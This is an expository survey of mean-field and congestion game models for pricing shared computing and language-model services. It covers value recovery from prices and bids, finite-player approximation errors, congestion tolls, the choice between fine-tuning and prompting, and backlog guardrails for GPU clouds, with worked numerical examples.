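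The proof for linear payoffs encodes a two-player game in the population. Half the players take the first player's role and half take the second's. In the first period, each player chooses a strategy by moving to a state that represents it. In the second, each receives that strategy's average payoff against the other half. Finding an equilibrium of the mean-field game therefore also finds one for the two-player game, which is already a PPAD-complete problem. Having a continuum of players removes each individual's influence on the total, but it does not simplify the strategic interaction between the groups.

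These results are consistent with Light's because payoffs or transitions in the hard games depend separately on the shares of players in many states, while Light's players respond to only a few aggregates. For two or more aggregates, Light replaces bisection with a grid search, which requires a lot of computation as the number of aggregates grows. With three aggregates and 100 divisions for each, the grid has a million cells.

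Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, instead rely on monotonicity. They assume that transitions do not depend on the population and that payoffs change at most in proportion to changes in the population, and they allow several equilibria. Their algorithm works directly with the share of the population in each state taking each action. Each step pulls the solution slightly back towards its starting point, which prevents cycling without the need for regularisation. The error after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T, so a tenfold gain in accuracy can take a hundred times as many steps. An example in the paper shows that this bound cannot be improved for this algorithm.

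Requiring population-independent transitions excludes some models of computing services. The waiting-jobs model meets this requirement because load makes running a job less attractive but does not stop the job from running. The auction among phone apps does not meet it because the other apps' bids determine whether an app's queue gets shorter.

### Recovering values from prices

Without congestion, a provider can trace out the demand curve, 1 − F(p), and so F, by trying several prices. With congestion, each observation gives the value of F at the full cost of joining, p + cx, instead of at the price p. The table gives three observations from the uniform model with c = 1.5.

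| Price | Share who join | If the analyst ignores delay | If the analyst includes delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | F(0.1) = 0.64 | F(0.64) = 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | F(0.4) = 0.76 | F(0.76) = 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | F(0.7) = 0.88 | F(0.88) = 0.88 |

An analyst who ignored delay would conclude that 64 per cent of jobs are worth less than 0.1, when only 10 per cent are. The observations also provide no information about users with values below 0.64, who never join at these prices.

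The provider therefore needs to know what delay costs users, which it can learn by changing capacity. Suppose 24 per cent of users join at a price of 0.4 when the delay is three seconds, and the same share join at 0.52 when it is two seconds. The full cost must be the same in both cases, so a second of delay costs users 0.12.

Price experiments on a few users need similar care. If a provider charging 0.1 raises the price to 0.2 for a small random group, the share of that group who join falls from 0.36 to 0.26. If it raises the price for everyone, the load falls only to 0.32, because shorter delays attract some users back. The experiment correctly measures how individuals respond but overstates the effect of a general price rise by a factor of 2.5.

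### Recovering values from bids

In the queue auction, a single set of bids can reveal the whole distribution of values. If g is the density of bids, the bid that maximises vG(b) − b satisfies vg(b) = 1, and so

v = 1/g(b).

For uniform values, G(b) = √(2b) and g(b) = 1/√(2b), which gives v = √(2b), so a bid of 0.18 correctly implies a value of 0.6. Applying the formula to every bid produces a sample of values whose CDF is F.

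The same calculation works with percentiles. In the uniform case, the bids at the 55th and 65th percentiles are about 0.151 and 0.211. The difference of 0.06 buys a tenth of the queue, so the user at the 60th percentile values the whole queue at 0.6. With real data, this estimate is noisy if the percentiles are close together, but if they are far apart it averages over users with different values.

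The formula also provides a test of the model. Users with higher values should bid more, so 1/g(b) should never fall as b rises, which means that bids should be no more densely packed at higher levels than at lower ones. A peak in the middle of the bid distribution would be evidence against the model, though it could also mean that users favour round numbers. If bids are capped, we cannot recover the exact values of users who bid the cap. In the earlier example with a cap of 1/4, we can infer only that these users have values of at least 0.5.

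### Estimating a game with many players

The data often contain choices instead of bids, and the analyst can only partly observe how users differ. Menzel (2012), in *Inference for Games with Many Players*, studies games in which players choose among a few actions and respond to the share of players choosing each one. As the number of players grows, the equilibrium shares approach those of the continuum model. Conversely, finite games have equilibria close to each continuum equilibrium that would survive a small change in payoffs.

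This simplifies estimation because the analyst can treat the observed load as a fixed characteristic of the market and estimate each user's decision as if it were an ordinary individual choice. If the model has several equilibria, the analyst doesn't need a theory of which one occurs, because the observed load shows which one did.

Menzel also proves a law of large numbers and a central limit theorem for such estimates, which justify standard errors. What players know about each other does not affect the limiting equilibria, but it can affect the standard errors. In simulations, bias-corrected estimates performed reasonably well with as few as 10 to 15 players.

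All users in one market face the same load, so the method cannot use data from that market alone to separate the load's effect on their decisions from a general reluctance to join. The analyst usually needs data from several markets with different loads. If unobserved conditions such as an outage affect everyone in a market, the analyst also needs a variable that shifts demand but is unrelated to those conditions.

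### A calibration on language-model usage

Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, fitted a congestion model called PriLLM to data from OpenRouter, a platform that gives apps access to many language models. The data cover the 20 most active apps and 20 most used models from 13 April to 23 July 2025. Each app counts as one user with a fixed demand for tokens, which it divides among providers. For app i, the cost per token from provider j is

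p_j + w_q Q_j + w_d d_ij − b_j,

where p_j is the price, Q_j is congestion (total usage divided by capacity), d_ij is the delay before a response starts, and b_j is the value that users see in the provider's model. Apps are large enough to affect congestion themselves, and the model takes this into account, so it is a game with finitely many players instead of a mean-field game. It has a unique equilibrium, which a computer can find by minimising a potential function.

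The fitting procedure assumes that the observed traffic is already in equilibrium. An app that divides its tokens among several providers must then have the same marginal cost at each, which gives a first estimate of each b_j. The procedure then adjusts b_j and the weights w_q and w_d to bring the predicted traffic closer to the observed traffic. In the market for coding, with 13 providers and 8 apps, the fitted model explains about 90 per cent of the variance in token flows (R² = 0.898), with a mean absolute error of 3.56 million tokens. It fits better than a general-purpose prediction method and better than versions without b_j or congestion.

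The model's inputs probably account for some of this fit. The model is given each app's total demand and predicts only how the app divides it among providers. Guo and colleagues also estimate each provider's capacity as its token usage divided by its speed. A popular provider therefore gets a large estimated capacity, which makes the model predict heavy use of it. Since congestion is usage divided by capacity, this estimate also makes congestion at the observed traffic equal to speed, so faster providers appear more congested. The b_j terms can compensate for this in the fit, but the estimated weight on congestion is then hard to interpret. Some of the delays are also simulated.

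The calibration shows that a small model with a unique equilibrium can reproduce the main pattern of which apps use which providers, but it doesn't show how apps would respond to a new price, which a provider needs to know to set prices. The paper's pricing method earned 95.1 per cent of the maximum profit in the coding market, but both profits were calculated with the model, so the comparison tests the method's speed and accuracy, not the model.

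In the congested service, a model can fit the data exactly and still predict badly. Suppose 36 per cent of users join at a price of 0.1. The uniform model with c = 1.5 fits this exactly, but so does a model without congestion in which values are exponentially distributed with a mean of about 0.1. If the price rises to 0.2, the first model predicts a load of 0.32 and the second a load of 0.13. Only data from after a price change can show which model is right.

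## How many players are enough

A continuum model only approximates a service with a finite number of users, and it has two separate errors. It leaves out random variation in the load, which averages out completely only with infinitely many independent users. It also leaves out market power, the small effect that a real user has on the load or the price and may take into account. Both errors usually shrink as the number of users n grows, but at different rates.

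### Chance

In the free-access service with c = 1, users join if their job is worth at least 1/2. If values are independent draws from the uniform distribution, each user joins with probability 1/2, and the load has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. This is 0.05 with 100 users and 0.005 with 10,000, so reducing the standard deviation by a factor of ten requires a hundred times as many users.

How much this matters depends on how delay responds to load. Here delay is proportional to load, so busy and quiet periods cancel out, and the average delay is close to the continuum model's prediction. The number of users matters more when capacity has a hard limit. If a provider has capacity for 55 per cent of its users, demand exceeds capacity about 14 per cent of the time with 100 users, but almost never with 10,000, because the limit is then ten standard deviations above the average load. Lee's normal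 approximation for a provider that grants the smallest requests first corrects for the same kind of error.

These figures assume that users decide independently. Suppose instead that any two users' decisions have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because many of them work the same hours. The standard deviation of the load then never falls below 0.05, however many users there are, so the load from a million such users is no more predictable than the load from 100 independent ones. The model has to include the common cause, such as the time of day.

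### Market power

Suppose a provider divides a machine among n users in proportion to their payments. A user who pays w, while the others together pay Y, gets a share w/(w + Y). If the whole machine is worth v to each user, and a share of it is worth that share of v, the payoff is

vw/(w + Y) − w.

The total payment W = w + Y is also the price of the whole machine. Users who take this price as given want to pay more whenever W is below v and nothing when it is above v, so the price settles at v. But a user who anticipates their effect on the price knows that paying more also makes their existing share more expensive. Their best payment satisfies vY/W² = 1. If all users are identical, Y = (1 − 1/n)W, and so

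W = v(1 − 1/n).

Together, two users pay 50 per cent of the price-taking amount, ten pay 90 per cent and 100 pay 99 per cent. With n users, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, so it shrinks faster than the error from chance.

The lower payments waste nothing when users are identical, since each gets 1/n of the machine either way. Users who differ get the wrong shares. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, give the general condition for a user who pays a positive amount. With the machine's capacity set to 1, it is

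U′(d)(1 − d) = W,

where d is the user's share and U′(d) is the value of slightly more capacity. Users act as if extra capacity were worth less than it is, by a fraction equal to their own share, so those with the largest shares hold back the most. For example, if the machine is worth 1 to one user and 0.5 to another, they get 2/3 and 1/3 of it. The total value is then 5/6, although giving the first user the whole machine would produce 1.

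Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that this loss never exceeds a quarter of the highest possible total value. The result holds for two or more users, as long as more capacity is always worth something and each addition is worth no more than the last. It also extends to networks in which users pay for capacity on several links. With only one user there is no equilibrium, because any positive payment buys the whole machine, so the user could always pay less.

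The 25 per cent limit applies to fixed capacity. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2005) covers a provider that can add capacity at a rising marginal cost. The loss is then at most about 34 per cent of the highest possible value net of costs.

Both limits assume that users can keep the money they don't spend. In a credit system, unspent credits may be worth nothing. *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* (Feldman, Lai and Zhang, 2005) studies users who each divide a fixed budget among several machines. In the worst case, the share of the possible value that m users achieve falls in proportion to 1/√m, so the worst case gets worse as the number of users grows.

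Ten machines and 110 users, each with a budget of 1, illustrate their worst case. Ten users are specialists, who each need a different machine and value it at 1. The other 100 are generalists, who value every machine at 0.1. In equilibrium the generalists spread their budgets evenly, so each machine receives 10 from generalists and 1 from its specialist. Each specialist gets only 1/11 of the machine it needs, and the total value is about 1.8 instead of the maximum of 10.

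This loss arises because generalists have no better use for their credits, and because equal budgets do not reflect how much more the specialists need a particular machine. Market power does not explain it, since no user controls even 1 per cent of total spending and price-taking users would end up with the same allocation. A continuum model with the same budgets would predict the loss correctly.

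Typical cases look much better. In simulations by Feldman and colleagues with 100 machines, 5 to 150 users and random preferences, the equilibrium achieved about 90 per cent of the possible value regardless of the number of users. The number of users did affect whether simple behaviour led to equilibrium. When users moved small amounts of money from their least useful machine to their most useful one, bids did not settle within 500 rounds with fewer than 60 users, but did with more.

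### What the approximation theorems promise

The usual test of a continuum model is to have n players follow its equilibrium strategy and calculate how much any one of them could gain by deviating. Suppose 100 users of the free-access service follow the continuum rule of joining if v is at least 1/2. A joiner then faces an average load of 0.505, because their own job adds 0.01 and, on average, half of the other 99 users join. Users with values between 0.5 and 0.505 would therefore do better to stay out, but they would gain at most 0.005 by doing so. For n users the largest gain is 1/(2n), so the rule is an approximate equilibrium.

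That calculation applies to decisions users make before they know the load. Once they know it, they may have larger regrets. For example, a user with a value of 0.55 is right to join, but about 16 per cent of the time more than 55 of the 100 users join, and this user loses.

Chen, Wu and Xu work through a similar example with two roads in *Obvious approximate symmetric equilibrium in games with many players*. Travel time on the wide road equals the share of drivers using it, and on the narrow road it is twice the share. With a continuum of drivers, a third take the narrow road. If each of n drivers takes it with probability 1/3, a driver who always took the wide road would save 1/(3n) on average. With 100 drivers, this is about 0.5% of the journey time.

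Chen and colleagues' general theorem covers games in which payoffs depend continuously on a player's own action and on the distribution of actions. The continuum strategy is an ε-equilibrium of the finite games, and ε shrinks to zero as those games approach the continuum game. Their definition of ε-equilibrium is slightly weaker than the earlier one because it allows a fraction ε of the players to gain more than ε by deviating.

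The theorem also requires a kind of continuity in the strategy, meaning that players with nearly the same characteristics must behave in nearly the same way, except at characteristics that have zero weight in the population. The joining rule meets this condition because behaviour changes abruptly only at v = 1/2. A model with finitely many types always meets it.

An artificial example in the paper shows that the theorem can fail without this condition. Players numbered from 0 to 1 each choose 0 or 1, and they do better the further their choice is from the share of players choosing 1. If that share is one half, everyone is indifferent. In one equilibrium, therefore, every player with a rational number chooses 1, while the rest randomise so that half the population chooses 1. The players with rational numbers have zero weight in the continuum, but a finite game with players 1/n, 2/n and so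 on up to 1 contains only such players. Everyone in it then chooses 1, and each player could gain almost 1 by switching.

Chen and colleagues also prove, conversely, that if approximate equilibria of ever larger games converge to a distribution of actions and the approximation error vanishes, that distribution is an equilibrium of the continuum game. The full set of continuum equilibria therefore includes every outcome that persists as the population grows.

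Neither theorem guarantees that the finite game has an exact equilibrium near the continuum one. Suppose one option has a payoff of 0 and the other has a payoff of (x − θ)², where x is the share of players choosing it and θ is an irrational number such as 1/√2. In the continuum, x = θ is an equilibrium because both payoffs are then 0. With finitely many players, x is rational and never equals θ. The second option's payoff is therefore always positive, and everyone chooses it in the only equilibrium. Menzel's result on finite games excludes cases like this one, because even a tiny increase in the second option's payoff would eliminate the continuum equilibrium at x = θ.

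The error is usually of order 1/√n. Chen and colleagues come very close to this rate for road networks in which travel times change at most in proportion to traffic. Foguen Tchuendom and colleagues find the same order for competing start-ups. Simulations in Grassi's bachelor's thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026), also show it for a related error, the gap between a finite population's distribution and the continuum's path over time.

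The 1/√n rate comes from chance and can overstate the error. In the road and congested service examples, the error is only of order 1/n because costs are linear and chance averages out. A rate also leaves out the constant that multiplies it, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether 500 users are enough for a particular service. It is usually better to calculate the largest gain from deviating for the actual n, as above, or to simulate it.

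### A contest that gets worse with more players

A decision based on the continuum prediction can turn out badly even when equilibrium behaviour converges to that prediction. Nutz and Zhang (2023) analyse such a contest in *Mean Field Contest with Singularity*. Each player starts with a stake, here set to 1, that moves up and down at random. Players can stop whenever they like, and anyone whose stake reaches zero is out. They cannot see each other's stakes, and prizes depend on the ranking of the final stakes.

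In the simplest version, the random movements are a fair gamble, so a player can achieve any distribution of final stakes whose average is at most 1. An organiser with a fixed prize budget wants the lowest-ranked player in the top half, roughly the median player, to do as well as possible.

With a continuum of players, the best scheme divides the budget equally among the top half. Players then gamble until they reach 0 or 2, and half of them end up at 2. No scheme can do better, because if half the players finished above 2, the average would exceed 1.

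With n players and fair gambles, the best scheme still pays equal prizes, but to slightly more than half the players. As n grows, the results of paying exactly half get worse, even though the best share approaches one half. The table gives the expected median result, calculated from Nutz and Zhang's formulas.

| Players | Best number of prizes | Result with that number | Result with prizes for half |
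|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 61 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 1,024 | 560 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| Limit | Half | 2 | 1 |

The continuum design is optimal for four players. It achieves about two thirds of the best result for 100 players, and only half in the limit as the number of players grows.

This follows from how players choose when to stop. Because gambles are fair, a player's chance of a prize must be proportional to their final stake, over the range of stakes that players use. Otherwise someone could improve their chance by gambling between two other stakes. When half the players get prizes, a player with a final stake of 2 is certain to win one, and a player with a final stake of 1 wins half the time.

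With an even number of players and prizes for half of them, a player whose final stake is at the median of the distribution from which everyone's results are drawn has an even chance of a prize, which corresponds to a stake of 1. Players slightly higher in the distribution are almost certain of a prize and stop near 2, while those slightly lower have almost no chance and end near 0. The range of ranks between these extremes narrows in proportion to 1/√n, so the distribution as a whole approaches the continuum's, with half the players at 0 and half at 2. The median player's stake, however, stays at 1 for any n.

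Adding prizes lowers the range. With 61 prizes for 100 players, the median player wins about 95 per cent of the time. The highest stake anyone aims for falls from 2 to 1.64, which is a small drop given how close the median player moves to the top.

In the continuum model, if the organiser pays slightly fewer than half the players, the predicted median result drops from 2 to 0, because more than half then finish with nothing. The best continuum design pays just enough players to avoid this drop, so with finitely many players, chance causes it about half the time. Moving a threshold slightly in both directions is therefore a useful check on any continuum design. Nutz and Zhang had earlier studied a smoother contest, in which players control how quickly they are likely to succeed, and found that the continuum design came within order 1/n of the best.

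The contest also fails the test of the previous section. Nutz and Zhang prove that the continuum strategy is an approximate equilibrium for large n if and only if prizes change continuously with rank. Here only the top half win, so the prize drops abruptly at the middle rank. Suppose everyone gambles until they reach 0 or 2. About half the time, fewer of a player's rivals reach 2 than there are prizes. In those cases, a player who stops just above 0 instead of at 0 outranks everyone who lost their whole stake and wins a leftover prize. Stopping there raises the player's chance of winning from 1/2 to almost 3/4 while barely lowering their chance of reaching 2, and the gain does not disappear as n grows.

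### When a few buyers are large

So far the players have been about equal in size. When a few AI laboratories or cloud firms buy much of a provider's capacity, the number of customers is a poor guide to how well a continuum model will work. Suppose one laboratory accounts for 40 per cent of potential demand, another for 20 per cent, and 10,000 small customers share the rest equally. If each buyer is active with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the load, as a fraction of potential demand, is 0.5 times the square root of the sum of squared shares, or about 0.22. Five equal buyers would give the same figure, while 10,002 equal buyers would give 0.005.

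A player is whoever makes the decision. An app with a million users counts as a single buyer if it sends all their requests to one provider. Guo and colleagues' coding market has eight apps, so it has at most eight effective buyers, though their data leave out smaller apps.

A buyer's market power depends on its own share. Under Johari and Tsitsiklis's condition, a buyer with 40 per cent of a machine acts as if extra capacity were worth 40 per cent less than it is, however many small customers there are. The theorems do not cover a market with such a large buyer. Chen and colleagues' converse result requires the largest player's weight to shrink to zero. Feldman and colleagues assume equal budgets because a user with an extremely high budget can make the equilibrium very inefficient or unfair.

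The alternative is the mixed model that Aumann suggested, with a few large players and a continuum of small ones. Large players account for their own effect on the total, while small players treat the total as given. The model is still easy to solve for proportional sharing. At any price W, each large buyer wants the share d at which U′(d)(1 − d) = W, and small buyers want more capacity until its marginal value falls to W. These demands fall as the price rises, so bisection finds the price at which they add up to the machine's full capacity.

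Suppose the machine is worth 1 to one large buyer and 0.5 to each member of a crowd of small ones. The crowd keeps the price at 0.5, and the large buyer takes only half the machine. The total value is 0.75 instead of 1, which is the largest loss possible under Johari and Tsitsiklis's theorem. With a single small buyer the total is 5/6, or about 0.83, and with nine it is about 0.76. Adding small buyers makes the outcome less efficient because each of them has less reason to bid low to keep the price down, while the large buyer still does so. The small buyers then take capacity that is worth more to the large buyer.

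The result also depends on who moves first. If the large buyer can commit to a payment before the small buyers respond, it will pay 0.5 and get the whole machine, because no small buyer wants to pay more than that. This outcome is efficient. A model with both large and small players therefore has to specify the order of moves, which is unnecessary when every player is small. The order also has to be specified in games among a few AI providers, where the large players are sellers.

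In the congested service, a large user can improve the outcome. Suppose access is free, c = 1, and one firm owns half of all the jobs, with the same uniform spread of values as everyone else's. The firm takes into account that each job it submits delays its other jobs, so it submits only those worth at least 0.64. Small users submit jobs worth at least 0.45. The load falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the total value net of delay rises from 0.125 to about 0.140 per job, where the maximum is 0.167. The firm and the small users both gain, but the small users gain more because they replace some of the jobs the firm withholds with their own.

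If the firm has a tenth of the jobs instead of half, its cut-off is 0.54 and the load is 0.498. A continuum model would predict 0.5 for both. That is accurate enough for forecasting the total load, but it overstates the firm's own submissions by almost 10%.

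## Setting one price for a congested computing service

A provider that sells computing to thousands of small users is a large player, and it moves first by posting a price. Economists call the first mover the *leader*, the players who respond the *followers*, and the game a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg. An analyst solves the game backwards, first finding the load at which users settle for each possible price and then choosing the price that best serves the leader's aim, which may be profit or the welfare of everyone involved.

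For the congested service with uniform values, the first step gives x = (1 − p)/(1 + c). The method works only if each price has a single equilibrium load, as it does here. In the earlier example, where the service becomes more valuable as more people use it, a price of 1.2 could bring in revenue of 0, 0.48 or 1.2 per user, so the provider could not compare that price with others without knowing which equilibrium would occur.

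### The toll that corrects congestion

A user of a free service compares the value of the job, v, with their own delay cost, cx, and ignores the delay they cause others. If the load x rises by a small amount dx, each of the x users already on the service bears an extra cost of c dx, so the harm to them, called the congestion externality, is cx per unit of extra load. The total delay cost, cx², rises by 2cx per unit of load, and a new user bears only half of that.

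A job is therefore worth running only if v is at least 2cx. Users join when v is at least p + cx, so a toll of p = cx makes them run only the jobs worth running. With uniform values, a share 1 − 2cx of jobs is worth at least 2cx. Setting x equal to this share gives an efficient load of 1/(1 + 2c) and a toll of c/(1 + 2c). For c = 1, the load and the toll are both 1/3.

*Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) splits the cost of extra traffic in the same way for a system that sends classification jobs to several language models. Its congestion price for a model is the expected holding cost of one more visit plus the holding cost the visit adds to other jobs. The price includes both parts because the system minimises the total cost of all jobs. A toll on independent users should include only the second part, since they already bear the first.

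The right toll equals the harm each job does to others at the efficient load, which is less than the harm under free access. With c = 1, each job does harm of 1/2 to others when the service is free, but a price of 1/2 would cut the load to 1/4, which is too low. A provider could find the toll by trial and error. If it set each day's price equal to the harm at the previous day's load, it would charge 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and so on, halving the error each time.

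The harm to others equals the joiner's own delay cost only because delay is proportional to load here. In a standard queue with random arrivals and service times, when the machine is busy half the time, the total delay a job causes others equals the time it spends in the system itself. When the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time, that delay is nine times the job's own time in the system. This is one argument for spot prices that change with spare capacity.

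### Free access, the toll and monopoly

Payments only move money from users to the provider, so welfare per user equals the value of the jobs that run minus the cost of delay. This gives x − x²/2 − cx². The table compares three prices for c = 1.

| | Price | Load | Users' net gain | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 0 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Best toll | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.167 |
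| Highest revenue | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.156 |

The toll raises welfare by a third, but it leaves users worse off as a group unless they get the revenue back. Even with an equal refund of 0.111 per person, including those who stay out, everyone with a value above about 0.61 is worse off. For example, a user with a value of 1 pays 0.333, saves 0.167 in delay and receives 0.111, for a net loss of 0.056. In the priority auction, an equal refund left every user better off than a random order did.

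A monopolist charges cx + x. The first term is the congestion toll, which a profit-seeking provider has reason to charge because users will pay more for a faster service. The second is an ordinary monopoly markup, which makes the load too low. Welfare is still higher than under free access, because the markup does less harm here than ignoring congestion would.

That ranking depends on c. The monopoly load is always half the free-access load, and it is closer to the efficient load only when c is above 1/2. With c = 0.2, welfare is about 0.347 under free access and 0.295 under monopoly. The ranking also depends on the spread of values. Suppose c = 1 and every job is worth 0.5. Under free access, users join until the cost of delay equals the value of the service, so they gain nothing. A monopolist would charge 0.25, which is the efficient toll, and would keep all the gains. Monopoly is therefore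 better than free access only in total welfare, which counts the provider's profit equally with users' gains.

The provider also earns more profit if it solves for the users' equilibrium. With c = 1, a provider that treated delay as fixed would settle on a price of 1/3. At a load of 1/3, it would expect a price of p to attract 2/3 − p of users, and p(2/3 − p) is highest at p = 1/3. It would earn 0.111 instead of 0.125, because it would overlook that when a higher price drives users away, shorter delays attract some back. This price equals the efficient toll only because c = 1.

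The same method works for one seller among several. In the model that Guo and colleagues fitted to OpenRouter data, one provider takes its rivals' prices as given, computes how apps would redistribute their tokens at each price it might charge, and picks the most profitable price.

### When users also choose how much computing to use

Users of a language model can adapt it to their own work in ways that need very different amounts of computing. Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, study a continuum of users who share hardware and choose between two methods. *In-context learning* puts examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model further on the examples, which takes more compute per example. Each user also chooses the number of examples, N, to minimise

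error + rN(p + h(x)),

where r is the compute per example, p is the price of a unit of compute, x is the total compute that users demand and h(x) is the cost of delay per unit. A user's type describes both the task and how well pretraining, the model's original training, prepared the model for it.

To calculate the errors, Zhang and colleagues treat a task as a linear regression with d independent components, of which pretraining covered only k. Prompting updates what the model learned in pretraining. In the covered components, the error shrinks towards zero as the user adds examples. In the others, the model cannot learn from the prompt, so the error never falls. Fine-tuning blends the pretrained model with an estimate from the user's examples, and gives the examples more weight as they accumulate. In the uncovered components, it relies only on the examples, so it does badly with few of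 them but can eventually learn every component.

In simplified form, the errors are

prompting: 2σ²k/(N + 2σ²/ζ) + (d − k)τ, and fine-tuning: 2σ²d/N,

where σ² is the noise in the examples, τ measures how much tasks vary in each component, and ζ is the error in a covered component before the user adds any examples. Suppose d = 10, k = 5, 2σ² = 10, τ = 1 and ζ = 2. With 5 examples, the error is 10 for prompting and 20 for fine-tuning. With 40, it is 6.1 and 2.5. Fine-tuning becomes more accurate at about 13 examples.

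Price and congestion can change whether users prefer prompting or fine-tuning. Suppose prompting takes 1 unit of compute per example and fine-tuning takes 6. Users prefer to fine-tune when price and delay together come to less than about 0.02 per unit, and to prompt when they come to more. At the switching point, users are indifferent between the two methods, but each uses about 174 units if they fine-tune and about 45 if they prompt. The average load can therefore be anywhere from 45 to 174, depending on how many users choose each method.

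An equilibrium always exists, and its load is unique because, as in the congested service, users who expect more congestion demand less. Users' individual choices need not be unique, because the load is the same whichever of several identical users fine-tune.

A higher price never raises the load, because users respond by using fewer examples or switching to prompts. If identical users are split between the two methods, a small price rise makes some of them switch until shorter delays exactly offset it. The full cost of a unit, price plus delay, then returns to the level at which users are indifferent between the methods. With two kinds of users, switching by one kind can hold the full cost at that kind's indifference level for everyone. Small changes in the other kind's numbers or data quality then leave the load unchanged.

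#### Better models and heavier use

More precise pretraining relieves congestion because users then gain less from adding examples, but wider coverage can worsen it. Each example in a prompt improves the model in all the covered components, so wider coverage makes examples more valuable and users add more of them. For some parameter values, when compute is cheap, the load rises with coverage, then falls as users switch from fine-tuning to prompting, then rises again.

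The first of these rises depends on the questionable assumption that the pretrained starting point is no better suited to the user's task than a guess of zero. Under this assumption, a covered component starts with a larger error than an uncovered one (2 versus 1 in the example), so wider coverage makes the unadapted model worse at the task and leads more users to fine-tune. The final rise does not depend on this assumption.

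Load can also rise and then fall as examples get noisier. Users collect more examples at first, but eventually the examples become too poor to be worth paying for. If prompting is cheap enough, load also rises and then falls as fine-tuning needs more compute per example. At a given unit cost, a fine-tuning user who needs four times as much compute per example uses half as many examples, and so demands twice as much compute in total.

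#### Should a platform offer both methods?

Zhang and colleagues prove that adding fine-tuning to a service that offers only prompting never lowers the platform's maximum profit. At every price, the load is at least as high with both methods as with prompting alone, so a platform that charges more than its costs earns at least as much. The proof assumes that fine-tuning uses sufficiently more compute per example than prompting, and it leaves out any fixed cost of building and supporting a second product.

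Adding fine-tuning may not benefit users. In the example above, let the price be 0.01 and the delay cost x/10,000 per unit. With prompting alone, the average load is about 52 and each user's total cost, including error, is 6.67. If the platform adds fine-tuning at the same price, about 41 per cent of users adopt it, the load rises to 98 and every user's total cost rises to 6.89. Each user who fine-tunes gets a more accurate model but slows the service for everyone else, and in equilibrium the extra delay outweighs the gain in accuracy.

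Zhang and colleagues tested the error formulas on a small GPT-2 model with 22 million parameters. They trained it from scratch on linear regression problems in which only 15 input coordinates were ever non-zero, then tested it on problems with more. As the formulas predict, the error from prompting fell as the number of examples grew, then levelled off. A linear fit on the number of uncovered coordinates explained 96 per cent of the variation in the remaining error. Fine-tuning did worse than prompting with almost no training examples and better with 500, but the comparison was not quite equal because the fine-tuned model also received 500 examples in its prompt.

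The experiment shows that a trained network can behave as the formulas predict on the kind of problem they describe. It leaves open whether legal or medical tasks divide into covered and uncovered components, and it involves no users, prices or congestion.

The paper also surveys 21 companies that have released major AI models. The number whose customers could fine-tune a model through an API (an interface that lets software use the model), either directly or through a partner such as Amazon, rose from 2 (9.5 per cent) in 2021 to 15 (71.4 per cent) in 2025. The trend is consistent with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because the theorem shows only that the second method does not reduce profit, which is also consistent with no change. Competition or cheaper fine-tuning software could equally explain the increase.

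### Backlogs that waiting cannot clear

In the models so far, a long enough delay deters every customer. *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* shows what can go wrong when some tenants of a GPU cloud do not mind waiting. Tenants in this model, described earlier, submit less work when the price P rises. Longer delays also deter tenants with deadlines, but not those running speculative jobs, for example.

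As the backlog grows, the delay-sensitive tenants stop submitting. The rest continue at a rate that depends only on the price. The backlog is *drainable* if this residual demand is less than the capacity to serve it:

Λ₀(P) < Sμ,

where Λ₀(P) is the residual demand, S the number of active GPUs and μ the work each completes per period. This condition is the guardrail. If residual demand exceeds capacity, the backlog grows forever. If the guardrail holds and the periods are short enough, the backlog converges to the same level from any starting point.

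With the paper's parameters, half the tenants are insensitive to delay, and their combined demand at price P is 5.6/P − 0.5. Each GPU completes 0.8 units per period. Four GPUs can clear any backlog at a price above about 1.51, but two can do so only at a price above 2.67. The lowest price that allows the service to clear a backlog therefore depends on how many GPUs are running, and new ones take time to start.

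An *action shield* applies the guardrail in a changing system. Before the platform carries out a proposed price and capacity target, the shield makes a conservative estimate of the capacity that will be active and, if necessary, raises the price to keep residual demand at least 5 per cent below that estimate. If no permitted price is high enough, the shield sets both the price and the capacity target to their maximums. If the shield finds a safe price, the estimated capacity is above zero and only delay-insensitive tenants remain, the backlog is certain to shrink.

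The paper tests the shield in simulations with an algorithm that learns prices and capacity targets by trial and error. The algorithm repeatedly let the backlog reach the simulation's upper limit when unshielded, but took no unsafe actions in evaluation when shielded. Its average return was 339.04 with the shield and 30.64 without it. In a second test, every tenant's value of work tripled for 30 periods. The unshielded system drove the backlog towards the limit, while the shielded one raised its price and recovered after the surge.

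These differences are large, but the shield used the exact demand parameters, including the new ones during the surge, which a real platform would not know. With two GPUs, the safety margin would disappear if tenants valued their work 4 per cent more than the platform believed. The comparison also uses only one learning algorithm, a fairly basic one, and a better one might learn to avoid low prices without a shield.

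### Rationing by limits instead of price

One objection to all these models is that AI companies often control congestion with usage limits and waiting instead of price. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026) reports that 16 of 29 products from AI-native companies were sold as subscriptions with a usage quota, the most common form of pricing. Even services that charge by the token have limits. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Anthropic's caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and six separate caps at OpenAI, any one of which can block further requests.

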